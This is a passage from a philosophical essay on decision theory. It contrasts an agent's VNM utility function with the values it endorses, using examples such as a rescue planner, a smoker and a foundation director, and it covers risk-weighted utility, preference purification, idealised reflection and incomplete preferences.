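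It's also hard to see √x as the more natural scale here. One of Greaves's arguments for the VNM scale is that it is more natural than rival scales made by applying an arbitrary function to it. In the planner's case, the rival is the simple head count, and the planner's VNM function looks like the arbitrary transformation.

### Is the caution defensible?

Harsanyi's assumptions also give the planner a reason to reconsider choosing the boat. Suppose there are 100 people in the water, each of whom cares only about surviving, and a random draw decides which 36 get into the boat. Each person then has a 36% chance of surviving with the boat and a 50% chance with the helicopter. The helicopter is better for all 100 people, so by the Pareto principle it is better overall.

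The theorem shows that this holds generally. Only two outcomes matter to each person, life and death, so each person's utility function adds a fixed amount to the sum if they survive. If the planner treats people impartially, these amounts are equal and the sum is proportional to the number of survivors. So she can't choose by √x and also satisfy the axioms, the Pareto principle and impartiality.

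The planner could reject the Pareto principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists who accept it when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. She might say that a night on which everyone drowns is a special kind of disaster, which isn't reflected in any individual's prospects. She would then have a reason to send the boat, but she would have to give up the idea that a rescue is good only insofar as it is good for the people in it.

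Fleurbaey and Mongin use a related argument to answer Sen. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare on a scale defined without reference to gambles. They then assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The welfare scale must then match each person's VNM function, up to the choice of zero and unit.

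Suppose that each person's VNM function is the square root of their welfare. A utilitarian thinks that two people with 5 units each is as good an outcome as one person with 10 and another with none. With both people counting equally, Harsanyi's theorem requires the overall ranking to add the square roots. The sum is about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome must rank higher, which contradicts the utilitarian's view. As Broome remarks, Harsanyi's theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Anyone who is cautious about one person's welfare must also prefer to spread welfare evenly between people.

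Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument is valid, but anyone who rejects the Pareto principle or the axioms for social choices can reject its conclusion. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examined other attempts to answer Sen. He concluded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but had not given a compelling reason to treat utility as a measure of amounts. Another proposal by Broome relied on strength of preference as well as the axioms. The link between VNM utility and the amount of good therefore always depends on an extra assumption, which an agent may reject without contradicting itself.

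### Risk-weighted utility

So far the planner has satisfied the axioms. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a planner who counts lives equally and dislikes risk need not have a VNM function. The theory separates how much an agent values each outcome from how much weight the agent gives to the better possibilities in a gamble.

List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting xₖ or something better. The value of the gamble is

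u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

We start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to get at least that much. We then add each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. The risk function r never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

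Suppose a second planner has u(x) = x and r(p) = p². She values the helicopter at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 certain rescues, as the first planner does. Both planners find any gamble that saves X people with probability p, and otherwise nobody, as good as p²X certain rescues. If we used the standard gamble to measure her utilities between nobody saved and 100 people saved, we would get √x, even though she has no VNM function.

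We can distinguish the two planners only by using gambles with other outcomes, such as ones with a higher minimum. Suppose 100 people are already safe and both planners count them in the total, so that the boat brings the total to 136 and the helicopter brings it to either 200 or 100. The first planner becomes less cautious as the total grows. She now sends the helicopter, because the average of √100 and √200 is 12.07 and √136 is only 11.66. The second planner values the helicopter at 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 125, which is less than 136, so she still sends the boat.

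Choices like those in Allais's example separate the planners more decisively, because no utility function fits the second planner's answers. Suppose she can either save 100 people for certain or take a gamble with a 25% chance of saving 600, a 50% chance of saving 100 and a 25% chance of saving nobody. She saves the 100, because the gamble is worth 0.5625 × 100 + 0.0625 × 500 = 87.5 to her. Both options include a 50% chance of saving 100, which we now replace with a 50% chance of saving nobody. This leaves a 50% chance of saving 100, worth 25 to her, or a 25% chance of saving 600, worth 37.5, so she chooses the second. To fit her first choice, a utility function would need 0.5u(100) to exceed 0.25u(600) + 0.25u(0), but to fit her second it would need the reverse.

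| Choice | Maximises expected lives | Maximises expected √x | u(x) = x with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 for certain, or an even chance of 100 or none | Gamble | 36 | 36 |
| 136 for certain, or an even chance of 200 or 100 | Gamble | Gamble | 136 |
| 100 for certain, or 25% chance of 600, 50% of 100, 25% of none | Gamble | Gamble | 100 |
| 50% chance of 100, or 25% chance of 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

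A utility function that flattens out as wealth grows cannot explain why someone is mildly cautious about small bets at every level of wealth but would happily risk $1000 for an even chance of winning a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that if people who maximise expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1000 or gaining any amount. To explain the small refusal, a dollar at the top of that $210 range must be worth at most ten elevenths of a dollar at the bottom, and the decline compounds over larger sums.

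The second planner therefore has no VNM function to compare with her endorsed one, so strictly speaking there is no gap. Her statement that lives count equally is true of the function u in Buchak's theory. But she can still disapprove of her risk function and wish she gave a 50% chance its full weight.

She has some reason to, because her caution can lead her to save fewer people than she could have saved for certain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the north coast or the south coast. If it hits the north, 100 people will be saved whatever she does. If it hits the south, she must choose between a boat that saves 100 people and a helicopter with an even chance of saving 600 or none. Before the storm, she prefers the plan of sending the boat, since planning to send the helicopter is worth only 87.5 to her. But once the storm hits the south, the helicopter is worth 0.25 × 600 = 150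 to her, so she will send it. If she foresees this, she will accept a deal that takes the choice away from her and guarantees 95 rescues, even though she could have guaranteed 100 by keeping the choice and sending the boat.

According to the encyclopedia, this kind of inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's. Defenders argue either that the theories can avoid the inconsistency or that it isn't irrational. Whoever is right, people can have such preferences, so the objection concerns whether the planner should endorse her risk function, not whether she has one.

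*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* favors keeping expected utility and suggests adding "took an avoidable risk" to the description of the outcome. It imagines someone who faces Allais's choices near death, with the winnings going to children who will never learn how they got them. Nobody will feel regret, but the person might still prefer a predictable result. For the planner, we could value saving nobody after refusing a certain rescue at −50, while still counting each life saved as 1. The helicopter is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. Whether her utility function differs from the values she endorses now depends on whether she would endorse the −50.

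As acknowledged in the book, this makes the standard gamble unworkable. To measure the value of "36 people saved without taking a risk", we would have to offer it as a prize in a lottery, and anyone who chose the lottery would be taking a risk.

### An honest mistake about one's own utility function

Suppose the original planner, who chooses by √x, has only ever had boats to send. She tells a colleague that her choices maximise the expected number of lives saved. She is sincere, and she is right about every choice she has made, since she has always sent the boat that saves the most people. But her answer is false, because it implies that she would choose a helicopter with an even chance of saving 100 people over a boat certain to save 36, when in fact she would choose the boat.

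She has confused how she ranks rescues that are sure to succeed with how she would choose between risky ones. Knowing exactly how much good each rescue does would not correct the mistake, because she could still be wrong about how much risk she would accept. If she would regret sending the boat after reflecting on it, there is a gap between her utility function and the values she endorses that she doesn't know about. If she would stand by the decision, she was wrong about her utility function but already chooses as she would want to.

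## How can an agent consistently choose against the ranking it endorses?

In "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974), Richard Jeffrey considered a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but wishes he preferred abstaining. Unlike the rescue planner, who sent the better of any two boats, the smoker takes the option he thinks worse, even when he knows exactly what each option leads to.

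Suppose that on any evening Tomas can smoke, chew nicotine gum or go without. His choices fit a VNM utility function u that gives smoking 1, gum 0.4 and going without 0. On reflection he would endorse the opposite ranking with the same spacing, so his endorsed utility function is v = 1 − u. One evening he can walk to a shop that is certain to sell him gum, or to a kiosk that has an even chance of being open and selling him cigarettes. If the kiosk is shut, he will go without. He walks to the kiosk, because its expected utility under u is 0.5 and the gum's is only 0.4. Under v, the gum is the better choice, with an expected utility of 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the kiosk.

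The expected value of v is 1 minus the expected value of u, so the lottery with the highest expected u always has the lowest expected v. Because Tomas maximises expected u, he always picks the worst option by the values he endorses. Maximising expected u is also enough to satisfy all four axioms, whatever he thinks of his preferences.

Consistent choices are therefore no evidence that an agent endorses them. Some people with orderly preferences have thought about them, but a craving that is equally strong every evening also produces orderly choices. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey treats consistency as mere "representability in the Bayesian framework", meaning that some set of probabilities and utilities fits the person's judgements. He separates this from what he calls the substantive question of whether those are good probabilities and utilities for that person to have.

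### Desires about desires and rankings of rankings

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" is the usual starting point for describing people like Tomas. Frankfurt called a desire to have some desire a second-order desire. If the person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act, they have a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting the craving to move her to act. She would then have the second-order desire but not the volition. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, because he wants his desire to abstain to prevail, but he takes the drug anyway.

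Let X be the set of outcomes and R the order in which Tomas's choices rank them. Ordinary decision theory uses only this order. Frankfurt's idea, translated from desires into orders, adds a second order, R*, that Tomas wants his choices to follow. He is at odds with himself if R* and R differ.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists expect a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his remark that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Harsanyi had already separated a person's ethical preferences from their subjective ones. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thought this an advance but objected that it gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed ranking the rankings themselves to solve this problem.

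Sen therefore adds a ranking of all the possible orders on X. With three outcomes and no ties, there are six such orders. Tomas ranks "going without, then gum, then smoking" highest and his present order lowest. He might rank "gum, then going without, then smoking" somewhere between them. With Sen's ranking, we can say that Tomas would be better by his own standards if he came to have this middle order, whereas with Frankfurt's R* we can say only whether he has reached his goal.

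An ordering of three outcomes doesn't determine how far apart they are in utility. To get a utility function from Sen's proposal, Tomas has to rank orderings of lotteries rather than orderings of outcomes. If his top-ranked ordering satisfies the axioms, the function that represents it is his endorsed utility function.

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, builds a model in which such a function appears explicitly. On Ji's definition, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one had it. An agent who picks option x from menu A values that act of choosing at

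V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v is a VNM utility function for the ranking the agent thinks ideal, and r(A) is an option from the same menu used as a standard of comparison. Take a drinker who thinks he should prefer coffee to beer, with v(coffee) = 1 and v(beer) = 0. If he compares his choice with the best available option, coffee scores 0 and beer scores −1, which Ji interprets as guilt. If he compares it with the worst, coffee scores 1, which represents pride, and beer scores 0. If the menu has only one drink, the score is always 0 because he has nothing to be proud or ashamed of. In the basic version of the model, the agent has no preferences about the drinks themselves, so v reflects only his judgement of the choice and may be quite unlike the utility function that fits the drinks he actually orders.

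Ji also distinguishes preferences about choices from preferences about desires. Amy may be upset because the dishes are dirty, because her husband chose not to wash them, or because he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. Tomas may wish that he didn't smoke or that he didn't crave cigarettes. Only the first wish is needed for his choices to conflict with his values.

A person can have a second-order preference that she wouldn't endorse after reflection. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, imagines a woman, Sandra, who has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she preferred it, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. She might well abandon that wish if she thought it over. Gary Watson made a related objection to Frankfurt in 1975, arguing that a desire about a desire is one more desire in the conflict, with no special authority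 over the rest. Tomas's view of smoking has authority because he would still hold it after reflection, not because it is about another preference.

We also can't safely call the endorsed ranking what Tomas "really" wants. Knobe reports that most people think Sandra's aversion to heroin belongs to her true self, although she rejects that aversion. When a student feels drawn to one subject but concludes on reflection that she should study another, most people think the urge reflects her true self and the conclusion doesn't. These findings suggest that "true self" and "endorsed values" are different ideas, but they concern how onlookers describe other people, not what the student herself would stand by.

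### Folding one ranking into the other

Perhaps Tomas needs only one ranking, with more finely described outcomes. In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, people rank propositions, including ones they can't affect, such as "Tomorrow will be sunny". "Tomas prefers going without" is a proposition, so Tomas can rank it too. Leaving out the gum for simplicity, we can split each of his outcomes according to what he prefers at the time, just as we split the outcome of winning nothing in Allais's example.

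| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Goes without, and prefers going without | 10 |
| Smokes, and prefers smoking | 6 |
| Goes without, but prefers smoking | 2 |
| Smokes, but prefers going without | 0 |

Tonight Tomas prefers smoking, so he compares the utility of smoking, 6, with that of going without, 2, and smokes. If he could choose which preference to have, and would act on it, he would compare 10 for preferring to go without with 6 for preferring to smoke, and choose the preference for going without. One utility function fits both attitudes, and they don't conflict, just as taking an umbrella because it is raining doesn't conflict with wishing that it weren't.

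This works only because the craving affects how good the evening is. If Tomas cared only about whether he smokes, and ranked smoking higher, he would want a preference that led him to smoke, which he already has.

But Tomas thinks he should go without a cigarette tonight despite his craving, whereas the umbrella owner doesn't think she should have left the umbrella at home. He endorses the third outcome in the table over the second. No choice of numbers can fit both this judgement and his behaviour, because he smokes, and any function that fits his choices must rank the second outcome above the third. Adding guilt doesn't help. If guilt takes 1 off the value of smoking, he compares 5 with 2 and still smokes. The function then counts guilt as a drawback of smoking but leaves out his judgement that he shouldn't smoke, however much or little guilt he would feel.

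So we can include Tomas's regret about having the craving in his utility function, but we need a second function to represent his disapproval of acting on it.

### Where the divergence comes from

The traditional explanation is weakness of will. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a TV show during a coffee break but, after watching it, comes to prefer watching another. Stopping seems better by her own standards. But the paper argues that if an agent's preferences between her options are the standard of rationality, the main attempts to show that resisting is rational all fail. Criticizing her choice to watch the second episode requires some other standard, such as what she would endorse.

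Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what happens in such cases. In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Nora Heinzelmann favours an explanation based on delay discounting, the tendency to give future benefits less weight the further off they are. A common formula divides a benefit by 1 plus the delay in days. Suppose that a cigarette on Friday is worth 4 to Tomas, and that clear lungs for a swimming race the following Tuesday are worth 10. On the Sunday before, the cigarette is five days away and the race nine, so their present values are 4/6 = 0.67 and 10/10 = 1, and he intends to abstain. By Friday the values are 4 and 10/5 = 2, and he smokes. His preferences between lotteries can satisfy the axioms on each day, but a different utility function fits them on Friday than on Sunday. If he endorses the Sunday ranking, his utility function on Friday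 differs from the values he endorses.

Neil Levy, also on the blog, thinks the person's judgement shifts with the temptation. Tomas would then approve of the cigarette while he smokes it, and his choice would conflict with the view he returns to afterwards. On either account, he has a VNM function that conflicts with his values only if his weakness follows a regular pattern. If he resists on some Fridays and gives in on others that are exactly alike, no VNM function fits his choices.

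False factual beliefs can also lead people to choose what they would reject if they knew the facts, but these mistakes don't create a gap between people's utility functions and the values they endorse, as with the banana that someone took for wax. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that in some retail energy markets, rival suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. A customer who overpays because she misread a tariff doesn't rank a high bill above a low one.

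Habit is harder to classify because it can be perfectly regular but usually covers only familiar situations, while a VNM utility function has to cover every lottery. Suppose Tomas smokes after dinner without thinking, but when a friend offers him a raffle ticket for a carton of cigarettes, he thinks about it and declines. His after-dinner choice suggests that he prefers smoking to going without, but someone with that preference who satisfies the independence axiom would take the ticket. A gap between choices and endorsed values that comes from habit is therefore often limited to familiar situations, and it tends to turn into inconsistency when the agent starts to deliberate.

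The clearest source is a decision procedure shaped by something other than the agent's judgement. Suppose the directors of a housing charity agree, after long discussion, that the people who have been homeless longest should come first. A contractor's software allocates the flats, and it ranks applicants by how likely they are to keep paying rent. If the software always picks the lottery with the highest expected score, the charity's allocations satisfy the axioms but follow a ranking that the directors reject. This can happen without anyone being tempted or misinformed, because nothing has made the contractor's procedure agree with the directors' judgement. Nicotine may have done something similar to Tomas, if it has changed what moves him to act without changing what he thinks of smoking.

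### True preferences and pleasant experiences

Economists have two well-known distinctions that resemble the one between a VNM utility function and an endorsed one. Harsanyi's 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" distinguishes people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have with all the relevant information, after reasoning as carefully as possible, and in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice.

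This handles the misread tariff, and it handles Tomas's case if his craving is a passing state that a better frame of mind would exclude. But suppose the craving is always there, and Tomas is calm, careful and fully informed about tobacco. He may still prefer to smoke while thinking that he shouldn't. A person choosing under ideal conditions may not choose what he approves of, so his true preferences in Harsanyi's sense can differ from his endorsed ones. To make them coincide, we would have to define the favourable state of mind as one in which people do what they judge best.

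The other distinction, from the 1997 paper "Back to Bentham?" by Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, is between decision utility and experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, while experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. Each moment has its own experienced utility, and under the paper's conditions, the total for an episode is the sum of these utilities, each weighted by how long the moment lasts.

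Experienced utility also differs from endorsed utility. Tomas may enjoy every cigarette, in which case both his choices and his pleasure conflict with his values. Ines may take the hospice job out of duty, be miserable there, and still stand by her choice. People can also endorse outcomes they will never experience, such as their grandchildren's prosperity after they die.

*VNM expected utility theory* points out that an agent can't sacrifice its own VNM utility, because an option it chooses can't have a lower expected VNM utility than one it turned down. But a miserable Ines does sacrifice experienced utility, and Tomas sacrifices endorsed utility every time he lights a cigarette.

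### Is there a rational agent inside?

If people's choices don't reliably show what they value, economists might try to work out what those people would have chosen without their mistakes. Hausman calls this "preference purification", and many behavioural economists recommend it. Infante and colleagues object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a shell of faulty psychology. Economists try to recover the inner agent's preferences without explaining how this agent thinks or why its preferences should be coherent.

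Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just been given a coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to sell it back. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from it which valuation is mistaken, or whether the students had any settled value for a mug.

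Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has unlimited knowledge, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health, but these facts may not settle which is better, all things considered. If they don't, he is as inclined as Joe to take whichever is displayed more prominently, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by doing so. If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and there would be little reason to say that Joe already had it.

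Purifying preferences can also involve attributing mistakes to people who haven't made them. Some economists have proposed correcting a patient's answers about risky treatments by fitting a model in which the patient distorts probabilities, then replacing the distorted probabilities with the actual ones. Infante and colleagues consider someone who is told that an outcome has a 1% chance and is then asked how likely it is. He would presumably say 1%. Similarly, the second rescue planner gave an even chance of an improvement a weight of 1/4 but never believed that its probability was 1/4, so correcting her beliefs would change nothing.

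The objection has been influential. Thoma (2020) calls the version in Robert Sugden's later book a powerful critique of what Sugden names the "New Consensus" in behavioural welfare economics. But the objection fits some of its targets better than others. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Their original paper had already noted his view that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options, so he can accept what they say about SuperReasoner.

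Another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that purification can rely on structural rationality and so do without an inner agent. This is plausible in Tomas's case. His judgement that he should go without clashes with his preference for smoking, and we can see this without supposing that there is a second, wiser Tomas inside him. But he could resolve the clash by giving up either attitude, so coherence alone doesn't favour the judgement. We still need to ask which of the two he would stand by.

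The objection is strongest when the only evidence that someone endorses a ranking is that their choices are inconsistent. Joe has given no indication that he disapproves of either snack, so we shouldn't credit him with a hidden opinion. Tomas states his opinion, so we don't have to infer it from his choices, and he may have thrown away his cigarettes several times. Infante and colleagues themselves concede that a model with two competing systems is "perhaps reasonable" for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, or for former users who avoid anything that might make them relapse.

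Weakness of will is therefore still a source of real gaps when the person has shown, in words or by trying to change, which ranking they endorse. The charity's software is too, because the directors' decision is in the minutes and the scoring rule is in the code. Habit is still a source in cases like Marek's, if he does believe that rest matters more than money, but many habits concern things people have no view on. The misread tariff also still counts, as Infante and colleagues accept, because everyone prefers to pay less for the same electricity, but it involves only a mistake about the options.

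Even for Tomas, the objection leaves a doubt about how much of an endorsed utility function he has. He is sure that going without is better than smoking, but he may never have thought that gum is worth exactly 0.6 on a scale between them, and he might give a different answer on another day. Infante and colleagues compare this kind of precision to an economic model of unemployment that requires one home address for every job seeker, when some people have two and others have none. The economist has to fill in something, but shouldn't claim to have discovered where those people really live. The 0.6 doesn't matter for a conflict over whether to smoke tonight, but it does for one over whether to walk to the shop or the kiosk, because Tomas would endorse the walk to the kiosk at any value below 0.5.

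## Does reflection lead to a single utility function?

If Tomas, the smoker, would value gum differently on different days, "the function he would stand by after reflection" could describe several functions or none.

Suppose Noor runs a foundation that pays for clinics and theatres. She measures each year's results as units of health, h, and units of art, a, and combines them as

u = w × h + (1 − w) × a,

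where w is the weight she gives to health, between 0 and 1. Her grants may reveal one value of w. To say whether they match her values, we need to know which w she endorses, and she hasn't made up her mind.

### Values as what an agent would want under ideal conditions

In *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), Lewis (1999) defines values roughly as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On this definition, value depends on our attitudes, but we can still be wrong about it. If Noor favours a weight of 0.7 today but would favour a different weight under ideal conditions, she is mistaken. Lewis acknowledges that the definition is only a schema until someone explains what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

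*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) uses a similar idea to say what a very powerful AI should aim at. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants if Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded and his moral belief had grown stronger. The same test might exclude Tomas's craving.

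Yudkowsky doesn't assume this process always gives a clear answer. He uses "spread" for when the result is random or unpredictable, "muddle" for when it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for them to decide. In a later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts only to the extent that most people would want the same things.

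### Which conditions are ideal?

The order in which someone learns things could affect the values they end up with. Suppose a month on a hospital ward would, on its own, leave Noor with a weight of 0.9 on health, and a season with a theatre company would leave her with a weight of 0. If she does both, the first counts twice as much as the second. She ends up with a weight of (2 × 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6 if she starts on the ward, and (2 × 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.3 if she starts at the theatre. Either way, she has had the same experiences and would say that she now understands what matters.

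We need a reason to prefer one order before we can call one of these weights her real one. If a program stored its utility function, we could give it more knowledge and computing power and check that the function stayed the same. Noor has no stored function to check. On accounts like Lewis's, her values are whatever the right process produces, so we can't reject a process because it changed her values.

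Full information is the least controversial requirement, since it corrects errors such as funding a clinic that treats nobody. But even if Noor knew what every grant would achieve, she would still have to decide how much a cured patient matters compared with a good play. SuperReasoner, who knew everything about cake and fruit, was in the same position. A mind that could hold all the relevant facts might also be so unlike Noor's that she would have little reason to trust it.

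We could instead let Noor's own standards determine how she should reflect, but those standards may conflict or be bad. If she wanted to hear only from theatre directors, following her standards would leave her prejudices unchallenged. To object that she wouldn't choose this method after reflecting properly, we would need to know what proper reflection is, which was the original question. Requiring that a method lead people to approve of it doesn't help much, because converts to a cult usually approve of their conversion.

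Despite these problems, almost every sensible route might lead Noor to nearly the same weight, whatever the order. This is hard to test, because nobody can reflect twice from the same starting point. Even routes that end at different weights may lead to many of the same conclusions, such as that Noor shouldn't spend the endowment on luxuries for her office.

A long process of reflection is still reasonable for someone with no firm view. If all such processes agree, she learns the answer, and if they don't, she supposedly loses nothing. But if Noor is already certain that health deserves some weight, she would lose something she cares about if the process ended at w = 0.

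She may also have to decide on a weight rather than discover one. If she settles on 0.45 next year, she will endorse that weight from then on. That wouldn't mean the grants she made this year at 0.5 went against her values, because her values may not have specified an exact weight at the time.

### Can a reflective agent leave two options unranked?

Suppose Noor considers the different routes and endorses every weight from 0.3 to 0.6. She prefers one plan to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range.

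A clinic plan would produce 100 units of health and a theatre plan 100 units of art. If health has a weight of 0.3, the clinics score 30 and the theatres 70. At 0.6, the clinics score 60 and the theatres 40. Noor has no preference between the plans because their ranking depends on the weight. She isn't indifferent either, because if she were, a small improvement to one plan would make her prefer it. If the clinics produced 110 units of health, they would score 33 at the lower weight and 66 at the higher one, so the ranking would still depend on the weight and she would still have no preference.

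Philosophers discuss similar examples, such as the choice between a career as a clarinettist and one in law. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* distinguishes two readings of that case. The person's preferences may be incomplete, so that in their view neither career is at least as good as the other, or it may be indeterminate what they prefer.

Small improvements don't prove incompleteness on their own, because the argument assumes transitivity, as Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. We could instead treat Noor's preferences as complete and say that she is indifferent between the theatres and either clinic plan, yet prefers the better clinic plan to the other. Her preferences would then be intransitive. Whether they are incomplete or intransitive, they violate an axiom, so no VNM utility function represents them. In *Small amendment arguments*,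 van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that such cases need not make rational choice impossible, and that they are arguably a problem only if the preferences are complete.

Noor might still give up her incomplete preferences if she saw that they could leave her worse off. Suppose she holds the plan for 110 units of health, and someone offers to swap it for the theatre plan and then to swap that for the plan with 100 units of health. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she ends up with ten fewer units of health and no more art than before. This is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to find compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

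The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that Noor can refuse the second swap by following a policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up 110 units of health, she won't accept 100, so she keeps the theatres. The policy never requires her to choose against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. If she doesn't know about the later offers, we can blame her loss on ignorance rather than her preferences. A money pump therefore forces completeness only on agents that won't adopt such a policy.

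Thornley also objects to the common claim that "coherence theorems" show that agents must maximise expected utility or accept avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover losses. The complete class theorem, which concerns decision rules that no other rule beats in every circumstance, does cover them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. So it can't show that an agent without such preferences will lose anything.

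John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences do pursue plans that are worse by their own standards. Suppose Noor starts with 100 units of health and refuses any swap that scores lower at even one endorsed weight. She won't accept the theatres, because at a weight of 0.6 they score 40 and the clinics score 60. She therefore never reaches a later offer to exchange the theatres for 110 units of health. Thornley replies that an agent following this rule looks only one step ahead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that agents who plan ahead by a suitable rule can avoid such losses even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

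Chance events raise a harder problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices Noor will face. After heads, she must choose between 10 units of health and 12 of art, and after tails, between 12 of health and 10 of art. She has no preference in either case. But planning to take the health after heads and the art after tails gives her an average of 5 units of each, while the opposite plan gives her 6 of each, which is better however she weighs health against art.

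She can avoid this by comparing whole plans before the toss and rejecting any plan that another beats at every endorsed weight. But if she can randomise between plans, each remaining plan is best at some single weight between 0.3 and 0.6. When she follows one, she acts like someone who had that weight all along. Her critics can therefore say that she still completed her preferences, but did so before the toss.

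*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies by distinguishing the plan an agent carries out from the plans it was permitted to carry out. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but going to the water would have been just as acceptable. If the agent meets options it had never considered, following the rule may fill in some missing preferences, but the paper proves that some options remain unranked however many choices the agent makes.

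This may not convince someone who uses "preference" only for patterns in behaviour, but it is a good answer to the question of what Noor endorses, because she would have stood by other plans too. Her grants can therefore fit a single VNM utility function even though her endorsed values don't.

Leaving options unranked may have other drawbacks. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that if agents with incomplete preferences never disprefer an option that can't turn out worse, any plausible theory of how they should choose violates transitivity. It also argues that the resulting money pump is more serious than the one used to defend completeness. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires completeness or transitivity. He requires only that an agent's preferences never run in a circle where each option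 is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. The proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also rely on this weaker condition. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also defends incomplete preferences, using the example of someone who can't compare a diving holiday with a safari.

### Rejecting independence on reflection

A reflective agent might reject axioms other than completeness. Scott Garrabrant rejects independence in his work on what he calls geometric rationality. In one version, an agent has several utility functions, each with a fixed zero, and values a lottery by taking the geometric mean of their expected values.

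Suppose Noor gives equal weight to her concerns for health and art. Under Garrabrant's rule, the value of a lottery is the square root of the product of expected health and expected art. Clinics that produce 40 units of health and 30 of art are worth √1200 ≈ 34.6. Theatres that produce 20 of health and 50 of art are worth √1000 ≈ 31.6, so she prefers the clinics.

Now a donor offers an 80% chance of a hospital that would provide 100 units of health and 30 of art. Noor must decide what to fund if the hospital falls through. If she chooses the clinics, she expects 88 units of health and 30 of art, worth 51.4. If she chooses the theatres, she expects 84 of health and 34 of art, worth 53.4. She now prefers the theatres, although independence requires that adding the same chance of a hospital to both options leave her preference unchanged.

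Noor's reason is fairness between health and art. Health will probably do very well, so she thinks art should come first if the hospital falls through. If the donor withdraws, she sticks with the plan because she still cares about how well health would have done if the hospital had gone ahead. A critic might expect her to pay to switch back to the clinics, and so to lose money on a change of mind she could have foreseen, but she doesn't want to switch.

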